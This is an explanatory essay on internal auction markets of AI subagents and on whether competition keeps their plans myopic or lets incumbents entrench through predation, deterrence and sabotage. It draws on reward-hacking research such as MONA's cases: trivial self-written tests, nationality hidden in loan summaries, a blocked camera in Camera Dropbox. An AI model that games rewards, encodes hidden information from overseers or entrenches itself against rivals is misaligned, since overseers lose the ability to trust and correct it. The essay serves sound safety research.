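# Markets of AI subagents: does competition keep their plans short or entrench incumbents?

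## An AI built as a market of bidding subagents

An internal market chooses an AI system's actions by auction, without a central planner to compare whole courses of action. The system contains many subagents, which are small programs or models that each hold a stock of credits, their wealth. At every step, each subagent eligible to act in the current situation bids for control, and may bid no more than its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid to the subagent that acted just before it, carries out its action and keeps any reward the environment then gives. The winner of the next auction then pays its own bid to the subagent that has just acted.

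Most work on such systems belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace a line of these designs back to the 1980s and call the field promising and underexplored. The design might also be useful for AI safety. A subagent's profit seems to depend only on its current trade, so competition might leave it nothing to gain from a long plan of its own. But a market can also have incumbents, and real firms sometimes take losses on purpose to keep rivals out.

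### One episode, payment by payment

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) includes the auction record of one solved puzzle from Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars back and forth on a six-by-six grid until a marked car can leave. Four subagents, here called A to D, took part. The system needed five auctions and earned a reward of 13 at the end.

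| Auction | Winner | Pays | To | Then receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6.749 | the environment | 7.369 from B | +0.620 |
| 2 | B | 7.369 | A | 9.208 from C | +1.839 |
| 3 | C | 9.208 | B | 13.741 from D | +4.533 |
| 4 | D | 13.741 | C | 13.853 from itself | +0.112 |
| 5 | D | 13.853 | itself | 13 in reward | −0.853 |

A bought control for 6.749, moved some cars, and sold the new position to B for 7.369. That second figure is A's resale price: what a subagent receives from the next winner for the state it leaves behind. A, B and C never touched the reward, and each made its profit by leaving a position for which the next subagent would pay more. The gains in the last column add up to 6.251, which is the reward of 13 less the 6.749 that left the market in the first auction. Everything else cancels, because each payment between subagents appears once as a cost and once as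 income. (The table leaves out a small charge for computing time and the share of profit that each subagent owes to its creator.)

D slightly overestimated the reward and lost 0.741 over its two turns, though Baum and Durdanovic note that it was making a profit on other puzzles. It could absorb the loss because wealth carries over between episodes. This helps a subagent survive an honest error, but it would equally help one that overbid to keep a rival from winning, and the ledger for a single episode would look the same in both cases.

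### From Holland's rules to Baum's economy

The payment rule comes from John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. His *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985) addresses credit assignment, the problem of deciding which early moves deserve credit when a long series of moves ends in success. Holland's subagents were if-then rules that posted messages to one another. Each rule had a "strength", which served as its wealth, and bid a fraction of it. More specific rules bid a larger fraction. A winning rule lost the amount of its bid, and the rules whose messages had made it eligible shared that amount. Holland compared each rule to a middleman, who survives only by selling for at least as much as he pays.

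Suppose a rule with a strength of 80 bids an eighth of it, 10, and its action brings in a payoff of 40. Its strength rises to 110. The next time it wins, it bids 13.75, so its suppliers earn more and can bid more in turn. Credit moves back along the chain one link per repetition, so a rule that acts n steps before the payoff waits about n repetitions for its share. Holland's remedy for long chains was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as going home. Because it is still active when the payoff arrives, it can pay the rule that started the plan the next time the plan runs.

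Holland also considered parasites, rules that post the message that makes a valuable rule eligible without bringing about the situation in which that rule can act. He argued that a parasite would go broke, since it pays its bid every time and often gets nothing back. But his argument covered only a parasite acting alone. He set aside the case in which a parasite acts at the same moment as a rule that does bring about the situation, and that case turned out to matter. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, recounts that parasites did gain wealth in these systems and that the problem proved hard to solve. Baum and Durdanovic report that Holland's systems rarely kept up chains of more than a few rules. They blame simultaneous action, because if every rule active at the time of reward gets a share, a rule can profit by being active then,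 even when its action does harm.

Eric Baum, then at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, rebuilt the market to close that gap. He called the result the Hayek machine in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996), and the Rush Hour record above comes from a later version. The design follows two principles.

- **Conservation of money.** What one subagent pays, another receives. New credits enter only as reward from the environment.
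- **Property rights.** Everything has an owner, and every trade is voluntary. Each auction sells the whole world to a single subagent, which alone may act on it, collect its reward and sell it on.

Baum and Durdanovic argue that if subagents also accept only trades on which they profit, a newcomer can earn money only by raising the total the environment pays the system. Subagents that trade badly lose their wealth to the others and disappear. The subagents in the experiments began as random code, so the designers relied on bankruptcy to produce sensible trading.

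They also ran the machine with each principle broken. When a change or a programming bug let subagents create money, the system learned to exploit it and stopped solving problems. When credits drained out too fast, the population collapsed into effectively random programs. In other runs, the auction picked its winner by a lottery weighted in proportion to the bids, so an owner could lose the world to a lower bidder. Those runs never solved a problem of more than six blocks in the test described below.

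The starting sum for a new subagent is the largest reward that any subagent has yet earned. Any subagent with more than ten times that sum creates a child, a randomly altered copy of itself, and gives it the starting sum from its own money. The parent then takes about a tenth of the child's profits. The system removes a subagent if and only if its wealth falls below the sum it began with. New subagents often fail, and the whole system earns less while they do. Baum and Durdanovic found that average reward rose when they suspended the creation of new subagents.

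The main test was Blocks World, an old benchmark in which a program must copy a stack of colored blocks. The program moves blocks among three other stacks until one matches the original, then declares that it has finished. It receives a reward only at the end, and only for a perfect copy. In its best run, the Hayek machine solved almost 90% of problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing learning methods reached at most 8 blocks, even though the experimenters signaled when the copy was complete. Both results relied on a built-in function that counts the blocks already in the right place. Without it, the Hayek machine reached about 50 blocks and the best competitor reached 4. The machine was less successful on Rubik's cube, where it progressed for a few days, unscrambled about half of the cube and then stalled.

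The system solved the tall stacks with a population of a thousand or more subagents, which fell into three types. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks, "stackers" added right ones and "closers" declared the work finished. Hundreds of them acted in turn on one problem, each for tens of moves. No subagent contained a plan for the whole stack, yet the system carried out sequences thousands of moves long for a single reward at the end.

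Chang, Kaushik and colleagues later built a market in which the best policy for the whole system is also an equilibrium among self-interested bidders. *Economy of Minds* replaces Baum's evolved programs with prompted language models, which are more capable.

### What myopia means, and why anyone would want it

A chooser is myopic if it picks whatever pays best in the current transaction or episode and gives no weight to later ones. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to write this down. An ordinary learner picks the action that maximizes the expected value of

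r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 leaves only r₀, which is the strictest form of myopia.

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) treats myopia as one kind of partial agency, in which an agent optimizes through some channels of influence and ignores others. For example, a program that learns to predict data could reduce its errors by improving its predictions or by making the data easier to predict, but ordinary training rewards only the improvement in predictions. Demski presents the idea as rough intuition and does not claim a theorem. It suggests that far-sighted agency, rather than myopia, needs explaining, since most learning processes reward short-sighted choices by default.

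Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their designers intend, want myopia as protection against deception. An AI that behaves well in training to pursue a different goal later is giving up reward now for reward later. *Open Problems with Myopia* starts from the observation that a system that never makes such trades would seem to have no reason to deceive.

A related worry is reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way that its designers would reject. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had a language model write tests for a programming task and then write code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so easy that passing them took almost no work. It stopped doing this when each step was trained only on its own reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step would be. However,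 this method also keeps the model from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists short planning horizons among its safety techniques and notes the same loss of performance.

A system's horizon can be short within an episode or across episodes, and an internal market treats the two differently. An episode is one self-contained run of a task, such as one puzzle. With a short horizon *within* an episode, each step is judged only by its immediate result, as in the experiment with the tests. With a short horizon *across* episodes, the system can plan up to the end of the current episode but not beyond it. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this second kind with a button that gives a reward of +1 in this episode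 and −10 in the next. A system that is myopic across episodes presses the button. A system that leaves it alone is giving up reward in this episode to avoid a larger loss in the next, and deception would require the same kind of trade between episodes.

Within an episode, the resale price lets a chain of subagents plan further ahead than any one member does. In the Rush Hour example, A gained or lost only on its own trade, but the price it got reflected what B expected from C, and so on up to the final reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn against this kind of link. Their method requires that the overseer's forecast not depend on what actually happened after the action, and when they let it depend on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return. Bids in a bucket brigade do depend on outcomes, because subagents that misjudge them lose money. A chain of subagents can therefore learn a multi-step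 hack just as it learns to stack blocks, even if each member considers only its own trade. Ruling out such hacks altogether requires something besides the market. Competition could at most keep a single subagent from profiting by a plan that runs past its own sale.

In the Hayek machine, subagents carry their wealth from one episode to the next, whereas ordinary episodic training starts each run without earlier gains or losses. A subagent's wealth caps its bids and determines whether it survives and has children. It can therefore benefit from a loss now if that loss leads to more control later, whether or not anything in its code represents the future. Conversely, *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and a market that rewards only short plans may still contain a subagent that makes long ones.

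### Two answers

The incumbent is the subagent that currently controls a state, task or market. An entrant is a new or idle subagent that could replace it. The designer wanted an incumbent to keep winning if it does the work best. An incumbent is entrenched when it keeps control by means other than being the best subagent available.

A subagent might be able to give up 2 credits now to bring about a state, several auctions later, in which the right action earns 10. The subagents that act in between don't pay for this preparation because they can't see its value yet.

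The hopeful answer is that rivals will bid the gain away. By the time the valuable state arrives, other subagents can see what it is worth, and they bid close to 10 for it. The planner either loses that auction or pays about 10 to win it. Either way, it loses the 2 credits it spent, and the windfall goes to whichever subagent acted just before. *Partial Agency* makes this argument about the parts of a neural network. A part that takes a loss to set up an easy success later must share that success with every other part able to exploit it, even though the others took no loss. The manipulative part may fail to "make rent", in Demski's phrase, while parts that avoid the loss grow stronger. Baum's entry rule adds to the pressure, since a subagent that grows rich starts producing slightly altered copies of itself, which become its closest competitors.

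The opposing answer is that the planner may have no equally capable rival. If the best rival bid for the valuable state in the example were 3, the planner would win with a bid just above 3, earn 10, and come out nearly 5 ahead after its sacrifice. Demski allows that once a learned component has begun to search intelligently for ways to reach a goal, others may know too little to exploit its strategy, and further training then strengthens that component. In a market, the advantage can compound, because the planner's profit adds to its wealth and lets it bid higher.

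An incumbent may also be able to limit the number of its rivals. In economics, entry deterrence means accepting a cost now so that rivals stay out or fail, and recoupment means earning that cost back once they are gone. One way to deter entry in an internal market arises under Baum's property rights, where the owner of the world can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else. Since the owner pays itself, it loses no credits, but it forgoes the price the entrant would have paid, so refusing makes sense only if continued control is worth more. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh already address such holdouts with a small rent, a periodic charge on the owner's wealth.

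The disagreement is about whether another subagent can bid nearly as much for a plan's result when the plan pays off. The hopeful answer assumes there will be capable rivals, while the opposing answer is that their presence may depend on what the incumbent did earlier.

A designer should first settle what each subagent is paid and for what. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a subagent is planning far ahead or just making a good trade, and a flaw in the accounting will outweigh every other incentive. The designer can then work out whether an incumbent would gain by deterring entry, by comparing what it would sacrifice with the value of the control it would protect. If it could gain, the designer should review the known methods of deterrence, in real industries as well as in software. The rules for auctions, entry and tenure should be chosen after this review, because a rule that blocks one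 method can enable another. The last step is to test the finished market by adding a capable entrant and seeing whether it can win.

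## Checking what each subagent is paid for

A designer can start by writing down everything that changes a subagent's profit in a single auction. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for it. Suppose subagent i wins the auction for the current state s and leaves behind a new state s′. Its profit is

r(s, i) + γ × (highest bid for s′) − (highest rival bid for s)

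The first term is the environment's reward for the action. The second is the resale price multiplied by the discount factor γ. The third is the subagent's payment for control, which equals the highest rival bid because the market uses a second-price auction. Subagents that lose the auction neither earn nor pay anything.

The formula has no term for the subagent's wealth, its profits in later auctions or what it did in earlier ones. Bids also have no upper limit, whereas Baum's subagents could bid no more than they owned. These simplifications make it possible to prove that the market works, but they may not hold in a market that someone builds.

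### Why subagents bid what a state is worth

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the reward for each move. In what Chang and colleagues call a Market MDP, the action in each state is the choice of a subagent by auction, and the winner's profit follows the formula above.

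The proof relies on a quantity written Q*(s, i). This is the total discounted reward that the system can expect if subagent i acts in state s and the best subagent for the job acts at every later step. It obeys the Bellman equation, a basic identity of reinforcement learning:

Q*(s, i) = expected value of [ r(s, i) + γ × max over k of Q*(s′, k) ]

In words, the value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move in the state that follows.

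If every subagent bids its Q*, the highest bidder in each state is the one that should act, and the market follows the best possible policy. The remaining step is to show that self-interested subagents would choose those bids.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a subagent's own bid affects only whether it wins. Suppose a state is worth 0.80 to a subagent. If the best rival bids 0.60, any bid above 0.60 wins and brings a profit of 0.20. If the best rival bids 0.90, the subagent can win only by paying 0.90 for something worth 0.80. Bidding 0.80 does at least as well as any other bid in both cases, so a subagent should bid what winning is worth to it.

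Proposition 5.3 of the paper derives what winning a state is worth to a subagent. If all the other subagents bid their Q* at every step, the next state will sell for the largest Q* that any subagent has there. Winning the current state is therefore worth the reward plus the discounted value of that largest Q*. This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the subagent's best reply is to bid its own Q* too. Everyone bidding Q* is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which no subagent gains by changing its bid alone.

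The result is stronger when the task has a fixed last step. At that step there is nothing to resell, so winning is worth only the reward, and bidding that amount is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do. Discarding all other bids for the last step fixes the resale price for the step before it, so the same reasoning applies there, and so on back to the start. Only the equilibrium in which everyone bids Q* remains.

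Without this process of elimination, worse equilibria are possible. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a state is worth 1 to one subagent and 2 to another. The first bids 100 and the second bids 0, so the first wins and pays nothing as long as nobody challenges it. The second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2, so it has no reason to change its bid, and the worse subagent keeps control.

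### What clones add

A Market MDP does not conserve credits. The seller of a state receives the highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest, and the market creates the difference. A subagent can therefore bid far above its nearest rival without paying more, which inflates the income of the subagent that acted before it. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

Giving every subagent a clone ensures that the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. Two subagents with the same abilities have the same Q* in every state, so at the equilibrium they make the same bid, which makes the highest and second-highest bids equal. By Theorem 5.5, it is a Nash equilibrium for every subagent in a cloned market with second-price auctions to bid Q*, and each winner pays what it bid.

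At this equilibrium, the resale price equals the value of the new state under optimal play. The seller's income is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms compute the same sum in a step called a Bellman backup, which updates their estimate of a state's value. In the market, a payment between two subagents replaces this step.

The winner's profit is then its own Q* minus the highest Q* available in that state. The best subagent therefore breaks even, while any other subagent loses the difference each time it wins control.

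Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that an agent that would earn zero profit has no reason to join the market, and that no owner would clone an agent, because the copies would compete away its profit. These objections apply mainly to markets open to outside participants, since the designer of an internal market can clone subagents without anyone's consent. But if wealth also decides which subagents survive, the best ones can't build up more wealth than the others when they only break even.

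Whether the clones share a bidding network also matters. In Chang and colleagues' main experiments, the two clones did, so a subagent that learned to bid 100 for a state worth 1 would meet a similar bid from its clone and pay for the mistake. Clones with separate networks guarantee less, because one could bid 100 while the other bids 0. Chang and colleagues also tried separate networks and found little difference in overall performance.

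### The theorem takes myopia for granted

The proof treats each auction as a separate problem, in which a subagent maximizes the profit from one purchase and one sale. The γ in the profit formula only scales the resale price. How far ahead a subagent plans depends instead on the algorithm that trains its bids, which may have a second discount factor for the subagent's own later profits. The subagent is myopic only if this second factor is zero.

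The equilibrium depends on each subagent counting its profit from one transaction at a time. Suppose a subagent has just acted and will receive the highest bid for the state it left behind, but can also bid in that auction. Everyone else, clones included, bids the true value of 0.90, and this subagent bids 100. It receives 100 as the seller but pays only the second-highest bid, 0.90, as the buyer. A myopic subagent gains nothing from this, because it counts the 100 as income from its previous transaction. A subagent that adds up its profits over two auctions gains about 99, and the equilibrium collapses. A rule that pays the seller only what the buyer pays would close this particular loophole.

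Chang and colleagues say that without the separation between one auction and the rest, the whole market would have to be analyzed as a repeated game. In such a game, the same players meet repeatedly and can base their bids on what the others did before, which makes threats and tacit agreements possible. The theorem does not rule these out, because it covers only bidders that ignore them.

Gemp and colleagues (October 2026) describe the theorem as a result about myopic agents. They list reliance on such agents as a limitation and leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work. In their markets, large language models do the tasks, but a small separate network sets each bid. They train only that network, using the profit from single transactions. They suggest training the language models on market profits as a next step. Because language models can make much longer plans, the assumption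 of myopia would then need checking again.

### Myopic parts, far-sighted whole

Even if every subagent is myopic, the market as a whole may not be. For example, a task might have three actions that each cost 0.10 and a final reward of 1.00, with full competition and no discounting. The last subagent will earn 1.00 and spend 0.10, so rivals bid the third state up to 0.90. The second subagent can sell for 0.90 and spends 0.10, so the second state sells for 0.80. By the same reasoning, the first state sells for 0.70.

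Now suppose that a different first action costs 0.05 more but raises the final reward by 0.20. The prices become:

| First action | First state | Second state | Third state | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, costs 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Improved, costs 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

The first subagent spends 0.15 instead of 0.10 and sells for 1.00 instead of 0.80, so the first state is worth 0.15 more to it (0.20 more from the sale minus 0.05 more in spending). This equals the net gain to the whole system. The subagent looks only one sale ahead and doesn't need to know what happens after that, because the price already reflects it, and the same arithmetic would work for three thousand actions.

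If subagents learn prices only from experience, the gain moves back one sale per run, as in Holland's system. Until the gain reaches the first subagent, that subagent loses 0.05 per run and may drop the improved action. Subagents that can judge a state's value in advance avoid this delay.

Discounting shortens the whole market's planning horizon. If each sale reduces the value of what follows by 1%, the extra 0.20 is no longer worth an extra 0.05 once the reward is 138 or more sales away. A lack of buyers can shorten the horizon more abruptly. In one of Gemp and colleagues' test markets, the only interested buyer could get a state for almost nothing, and the subagents upstream went bankrupt.

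### Gains that the resale price misses

The payment rule doesn't reward a myopic subagent for gains that it can collect only by winning a later auction. Suppose the first subagent spends an extra 0.05 on notes that only it can read, and that would let it carry out the third action for 0.02 instead of 0.10. Its rivals still bid 0.90 for the third state, and the seller receives no more than they bid. The earlier prices therefore stay the same, and the first subagent loses 0.05 on its first transaction. If it wins the third auction at 0.90, it makes 0.08 there and comes out 0.03 ahead. A myopic subagent doesn't count that 0.08 as a return on the notes, so it stops writing them, while a subagent that counts both auctions continues.

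A clone that could read the notes would bid 0.98 for the third state. The price of the second state would then rise to 0.88, and the first subagent would recover its extra spending through its own resale price. Clones thus allow a subagent to be rewarded for an advantage that would otherwise be private. The plans that remain unrewarded are those that are profitable only because no rival can use the result, and these are the plans an incumbent would need to entrench itself.

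Prices also limit some kinds of sabotage. Suppose the first subagent spends 0.05 to raise the third action's cost for everyone else from 0.10 to 0.25. Rivals now bid only 0.75 for the third state, so the saboteur can win it and make 0.15. But a second subagent that foresees the lower price will pay only 0.65 for the second state instead of 0.80. The saboteur then loses 0.15 on that sale, which cancels its later gain and leaves it down the 0.05 it spent. If the second subagent doesn't notice and pays 0.80, the saboteur gains 0.10 at its expense. The protection within an episode therefore depends on the buyers in the middle being able to judge what a state is worth.

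It weakens further when wealth carries over between episodes. The backward reasoning in the proof begins at a last step, with nothing left to win. But an episode's last step is no longer the end if credits earned in it can fund bids in later episodes. If a subagent takes a loss now and gains control later, the profit formula includes only the loss.

Limited wealth can also keep a subagent's bid from reflecting its ability. Suppose the third state is worth 0.90 to the best subagent, which has only 0.60 left, and 0.75 to a richer rival. The rival wins, the system loses 0.15, and the lower price of the third state distorts the earlier prices.

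Resetting every subagent's wealth at the start of each episode would restore the assumptions of the proof, if the starting sum is large enough for honest bids. A market like that of Chang and colleagues can do this without losing what it has learned, which is stored in its bidding networks. In the Hayek machine, wealth records which subagents have proved useful, and a reset would erase that record.

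### MONA, a direct way to shorten the horizon

The test-writing experiment described earlier used Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025. They call the overseer's forecast "approval", and the overseer can be a person or another model. MONA adds this approval to the immediate reward, and the market's profit formula likewise adds a single number that stands for the future. In a market, however, that number comes from a bidder that will profit from the actual outcome.

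Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control both. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives, for instance by making a bad action look promising. The method therefore targets multi-step reward hacks but not single-step ones.

They tested it in three settings.

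- **Writing tests, then code.** The reward for the tests covered their correctness but not how thoroughly they checked the program. MONA scored lower than ordinary training on the training reward but higher on a separate set of good tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A language model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and swapping the nationality did not affect its decisions.
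- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, and a camera then ends the episode. By blocking the camera first, the agent can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. A one-step horizon produced the intended behavior. Longer horizons produced the hack once they covered the whole path from blocking the camera to the second reward.

A variation on the loan experiment replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run, in which a second, frozen model read the summary and made the decision. The quality of that decision served as the approval. The model in training soon learned to pass on the nationality again, even though a different model now made the decision. An internal market has the same structure, because one subagent prepares a state for another, whose earnings depend on the result.

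Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. They warn that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and price it in without telling the overseer that anything is wrong. Filan (2025), in episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, describes the extreme case, explaining that if the approval equals the Q-function of the actual reward, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. In a cloned market at equilibrium, reward plus discounted resale price is exactly Q*. Such a market gives each subagent a short horizon, but the system as a whole optimizes over the full task.

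The evidence for MONA has gaps. Filan asked David Lindner, one of its authors, why the myopic agent did not write easy tests, since a reward for correctness alone would be just as high for easy tests. Lindner replied that the model grading the tests probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, and that the team had not tried a grader that checked only correctness. MONA removes the pressure toward a multi-step hack, but something else has to make the honest action more attractive. Lindner also said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them.

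*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the approval signal further. In the data released with the original paper, the ordinary learner hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did, and it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. However, its approval came from a perfect forecast, which a real overseer would not have. Heath replaced this forecast with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best run again showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Heath's experiments were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

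In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar present MONA as an alternative to their main approach of strengthening the overseer. They stress that the agent still has a reason to carry out long plans if the overseer can recognize and forecast their benefits. A resale price, by contrast, rewards any plan that later subagents can turn into reward, whether or not a person understands it.

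A designer who wants this restriction in an internal market could pay each subagent an amount set by an overseer's forecast instead of the next bid. The buyer's payment would then no longer match the seller's income, so the designer would have to decide how to cover any shortfall in credits and what to do with any surplus. The forecasts would shorten horizons only within an episode, so the designer would need a separate remedy for wealth carried over between episodes.

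## Calculating whether it pays to sacrifice now and keep control

An incumbent that faces a newcomer can share the market, or it can fight by accepting a lower profit for a while to drive the newcomer out. A firm usually fights by cutting its price. In an internal market, the incumbent bids higher instead, which also lowers its profit and makes it harder for the rival to profit.

Suppose the incumbent earns S a round if it shares, F in a round of fighting, and M in every round after the newcomer has left. M is the largest of these and F the smallest. Let p be the chance that the newcomer really leaves, and δ the weight that the incumbent puts on the next round's profit compared with this one's. One round of fighting pays when

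S − F < p × δ/(1 − δ) × (M − S)

The left side is the profit given up. The right side is the recoupment, which is the discounted gain per round from being alone, summed over all later rounds and multiplied by the chance of getting it. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) gives the version in which fighting always works (p = 1). *Predatory Pricing* (Bolton, Brodley and Riordan) uses the same comparison to define a price as predatory if it maximizes profit only because it excludes a rival or otherwise weakens competition.

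A myopic incumbent has a δ of zero, which makes the right side zero, so it never fights at a cost to itself. For any other incumbent, whether fighting pays depends largely on how long the fight lasts. In the table below, the incumbent earns 6 alone and 3 when sharing, loses 1 in each round of fighting, and has a δ of 0.9. If the newcomer is still in the market when the fight ends, the two share it from then on.

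| Rounds of fighting | Profit given up | Gain if the newcomer leaves | Chance of leaving needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 27.0 | 15% |
| 3 | 10.8 | 21.9 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.4 | 17.7 | 92% |
| 6 | 18.7 | 15.9 | never pays |

With a δ of 0.5, even a single round of fighting means giving up 4 to gain 3, so fighting isn't worthwhile even if it is sure to work.

### McGee's case against fighting

The economist John McGee argued in 1958 that predatory pricing would rarely pass such a test. Bolton and colleagues summarize the reasoning. A large firm that cuts its price loses money on far more sales than its small rival does. The rival knows the cut can't last, so it waits, and lenders will keep it in business if it is efficient. Even if the rival closes, it or a buyer of its plant can reopen once prices rise. The profit given up is therefore large, exit is unlikely and any gain is brief. As Milgrom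 and Roberts note, critics of the predatory pricing theory also held that there are cheaper or surer ways to get a monopoly.

McGee's point about costs is even stronger in an auction. Only the winner pays, so an incumbent that overbids to keep a newcomer out bears the whole cost, while the newcomer only misses a turn. An idle subagent is also like a closed plant that can reopen at almost no expense, because a stored program doesn't decay.

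However, the points about lenders and reopening depend on how the designer sets up the market. An internal market may have no lenders. If it deletes subagents that run out of credits, the incumbent has to win only once, because nobody can reopen a deleted program.

### Threats that a newcomer can believe

An incumbent would rather deter newcomers than fight them, but the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox shows why a threat to fight may not work. A chain has stores in twenty towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives payoffs of the following kind.

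| What happens in a town | Rival gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

The chain never fights a rival, even early on, when one would expect it to fight as a warning to the rest. In the last town, the twentieth, nobody is left to warn, so the chain will share, and the last rival knows this and enters. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain shares in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Chang and colleagues used this kind of backward reasoning to rule out bad equilibria in a task with a fixed last step.

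Kreps and Wilson found that a small doubt about the chain's preferences overturns this result. Suppose the rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain is "tough", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight, because sharing even once would prove that it isn't tough and bring in every later rival. At the payoffs above, a rival with n towns left, counting its own, stays out if it thinks the chain is tough with probability above (1/2)ⁿ. This threshold is 6.25% for n = 4 and 12.5% for n = 3, so the first seventeen rivals stay out and only the last three might enter. If the rivals initially put the chance at one in a thousand, only the last nine might enter.

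Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with a different model and calculated a limit on how many entries an incumbent that always fights would face. Suppose staying out is worth at least 0.75 to every newcomer, on a scale where a contested entry is worth 0 and an unopposed one is worth 1. If newcomers think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent fights automatically, an incumbent that always fights faces at most four entries, however many markets it holds. If they think the chance is one in a billion, the limit is fourteen. A reputation for fighting is worth more when the incumbent can use it more often and sooner. It also works better on newcomers that have good alternatives.

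These results matter for a designer because an internal market may hold thousands of auctions among the same subagents. Kreps and Wilson also analyzed the case of a single rival with repeated chances to enter. They found that when each side is unsure about the other, the result is something like a price war, in which both keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other gives up first.

A reputation only deters newcomers that know about past fights and act on that knowledge. The randomly altered newcomers in the Hayek machine entered regardless of what had happened to earlier ones, so an incumbent could bankrupt them but not deter them. A language model that can read the record of past auctions could be deterred, and the record would then show few costly fights. Milgrom and Roberts expect predation to be rare because a credible threat keeps most challengers away. A designer who sees no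 sacrifices in the record therefore can't conclude that no incumbent is deterring entry.

### Moves made before anyone enters

An incumbent could also act before rivals enter, by keeping its price low so that entry looks unprofitable. This is limit pricing, an idea associated with the economist Joe Bain. But a newcomer should care about prices after it enters, and today's low price doesn't commit the incumbent to anything, because a price can change within a day.

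In a separate 1982 paper, Milgrom and Roberts explained how a low price could still matter. The newcomer doesn't know the incumbent's costs, and a low price suggests that they are low. A high-cost incumbent would like to give the same impression, so a low-cost one has to set a price too low to be worth copying. The newcomer then infers the costs correctly, so although the low-cost incumbent has given up profit to reveal them, entry need not be any rarer than if everyone had known them from the start. *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing* (Gedge, Roberts and Sweeting, 2014) extends the model to an incumbent that has to signal repeatedly.

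The outcome changes if prices are noisy. In *Equilibrium Limit Pricing*, Mirman and Matthews (1983) let random shifts in demand affect the price after the incumbent has acted, so the price gives a newcomer only statistical evidence. They derive conditions under which the threat of entry leads to limit pricing that does make entry less likely. In an internal market with unpredictable rewards, a high bid would be similarly hard to interpret, because the incumbent could be very good, mistaken, or bluffing.

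Bolton and colleagues describe a related tactic called signal jamming. When a newcomer tests a product in one area to learn whether it could make money, the incumbent cuts its own price there so that the trial reveals little about normal conditions. A new subagent that learns a state's value from a few early sales is vulnerable to the same tactic, for example from a regular buyer that bids low during the trial.

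An incumbent can commit to staying in a market by investing, which it can't do by setting a price. Suppose a product costs 5 to make, 3 for the factory and 2 for running it. A firm that hasn't built a factory won't enter if it expects a price of 4. A firm that has built one can't get the 3 back, so it keeps producing at any price above 2, and a newcomer has to take that into account. Dixit's 1979 working paper *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, which became a well-known article a year later, studied how an established firm can exploit such investments. Earlier work by Michael Spence had concluded that firms deter entry by holding spare capacity idle. But capacity deters entry only if the incumbent would use it, and as the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain, Spence's conclusion relied on a threat that the firm would not carry out if someone did enter.

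The private notes in the previous section's example are an investment of this kind. Once the subagent has written them, it can outbid its rivals for the later action and still profit, so its higher bids are believable.

### What control is worth to each side

Even without threats, an incumbent may be willing to pay more than a newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. Suppose a monopolist earns 10, and a rival with a new patent would reduce that to 4 while earning 3 itself. The monopolist would pay up to 6 for the patent and the rival only 3, because competition would cut their combined profit from 10 to 7. The monopolist therefore buys the patent first, even if it never uses the invention.

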